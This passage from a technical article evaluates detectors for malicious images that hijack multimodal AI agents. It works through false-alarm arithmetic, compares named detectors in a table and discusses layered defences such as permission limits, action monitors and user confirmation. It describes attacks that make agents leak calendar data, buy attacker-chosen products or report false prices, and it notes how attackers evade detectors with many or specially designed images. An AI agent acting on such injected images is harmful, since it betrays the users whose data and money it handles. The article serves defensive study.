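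Suppose one image in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. A million images then include 100 malicious ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that are malicious, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

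The FPR would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half the alarms to be correct. Based on the minimum sample size given earlier, showing that a detector meets that limit would take more than 31,000 benign images.

The table applies the formula to measured rates, again assuming one malicious image in 10,000. Each detector's results would hold only if the attacks and benign images were like those in its own test.

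| Detector | Attacks caught per million images | False alarms per million images | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Yang's CLIP detector, on attacks like those in its training | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 38 | 2,110 | 1.8% |
| *Learning to Detect* at 1% FPR | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| CLIP with logistic regression, *WAInjectBench* | 3 | 3,160 | 0.09% |
| Representational Contrastive Scoring on LLaVA | 94 | 101,000 | 0.09% |
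| Any of the five, *WAInjectBench* | 50 | 138,000 | 0.04% |

Most of the differences between the detectors come from their FPRs. GPT-4o catches fewer attacks than the five detectors combined, but each of its alarms is about 50 times as likely to be correct. However, its FPR is uncertain because it is estimated from only two false alarms.

By the same arithmetic, a detector is more useful where attacks are common. If one image in 100 is malicious, for example among uploads from accounts that have already broken the rules, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% is right in 49% of its alarms.

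### Where an embedding detector is useful

The detector is best suited to sorting large collections. In the example with a million images, a reviewer who checked only the flagged ones would look at about 10,000 and find 95 of the 100 malicious images. At ten seconds per image, that takes 28 hours, while checking every image would take nearly 2,800. A false alarm wastes ten seconds of the reviewer's time, or loses one harmless picture if the operator deletes flagged images without review. LAION's removal of harmful pictures from its dataset was a job of this kind. The reviewer can also work without a threshold, starting with the highest scores and stopping when time runs out.

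An embedding detector can also select images for a slower, more accurate check. At the roughly two cents per image that Qu and colleagues paid for GPT-4V, checking a million images would cost about $20,000, while checking only the 10,000 flagged images would cost about $200. If GPT-4V confirms 90% of the real attacks and 0.2% of the false alarms, about 86 real attacks and 20 false alarms remain, so about four in five of the remaining alarms are correct.

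This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In Wan and Yang's detector, the second classifier removed only 61.9% of the false alarms. Both stages used the same embeddings, so a different kind of judge should do better, but probably not well enough to remove 99.8%. The judge also can't catch an attack that the embedding detector missed. The operator can lower the embedding detector's threshold to miss fewer attacks, but this means more calls to the judge.

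The detector is also useful against known attacks. If somebody is spreading many versions of one attack, an operator can collect a few dozen copies, retrain the head within minutes and search both old and new images for more. The detector also suits a fixed system with a narrow range of images, such as a classifier that always receives product photographs from the same camera, because benign images there are easy to collect and change little. The attacker may still adapt, so the operator needs to keep collecting examples.

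An embedding detector should not be the only protection for an agent that can spend money, send messages or run commands. Even if the detector's TPR is 95%, an attacker who plants 20 different images has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming its errors are independent. An attacker who designs the images to evade the detector needs fewer attempts.

False alarms also add up over a task. At an FPR of 1%, a task with 20 screenshots has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independence. *WAInjectBench* makes the same calculation for text. Its combined text detectors wrongly flag 2.5% of the comments and posts. A page has nearly seven of these on average, so the detectors would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

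Whether an alarm should stop the agent depends on how much harm an attack could do. If only 0.94% of alarms are correct, stopping is worthwhile when a successful attack would do more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless interruption. An attack on an agent about to transfer a company's money would easily meet that threshold, but an attack on one comparing hotel prices probably wouldn't. A sensible compromise is to let the agent continue after an alarm but take away its riskier permissions for the rest of the task.

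### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when the detector misses the attack, because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what a perturbation makes the model write. An agent that can't read private keys can't copy them, and one restricted to a list of approved websites can't open the attacker's page.

Suppose the limits block nine out of ten harmful actions and the detector catches 95% of attacks. If the two protections fail independently, one attack in 200 does harm. If the attacker evades the detector completely, the limits still stop nine in ten.

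Checks on actions cover cases that fixed rules don't foresee. Before the agent acts, separate software or a second model compares the proposed action with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a web page, a command to send a file to an unknown address is suspicious no matter which image caused it. A second model should see the request and the proposed action but not the screenshot, so that the attacker's image can't influence it directly. *WAInjectBench* lists this kind of runtime monitoring among existing defences, along with isolating agents.

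The agent can ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. The tool that leaked calendar data in the Trail of Bits attack had no such step. Users who get too many requests start approving them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only before the few actions that could do serious harm.

These protections don't help when the attacker's goal looks like part of the task. For example, buying the product in Seip and Hein's perturbed picture is an ordinary purchase on an approved website. Some of the VWA-Adv photos in *WAInjectBench* make a captioning model report a false price, such as $2.00 for a product that costs $23.50. Software can compare the reported price with the one in the page's code, and a spending limit caps the loss, but neither would reveal that a picture had influenced the choice between two similarly priced products.
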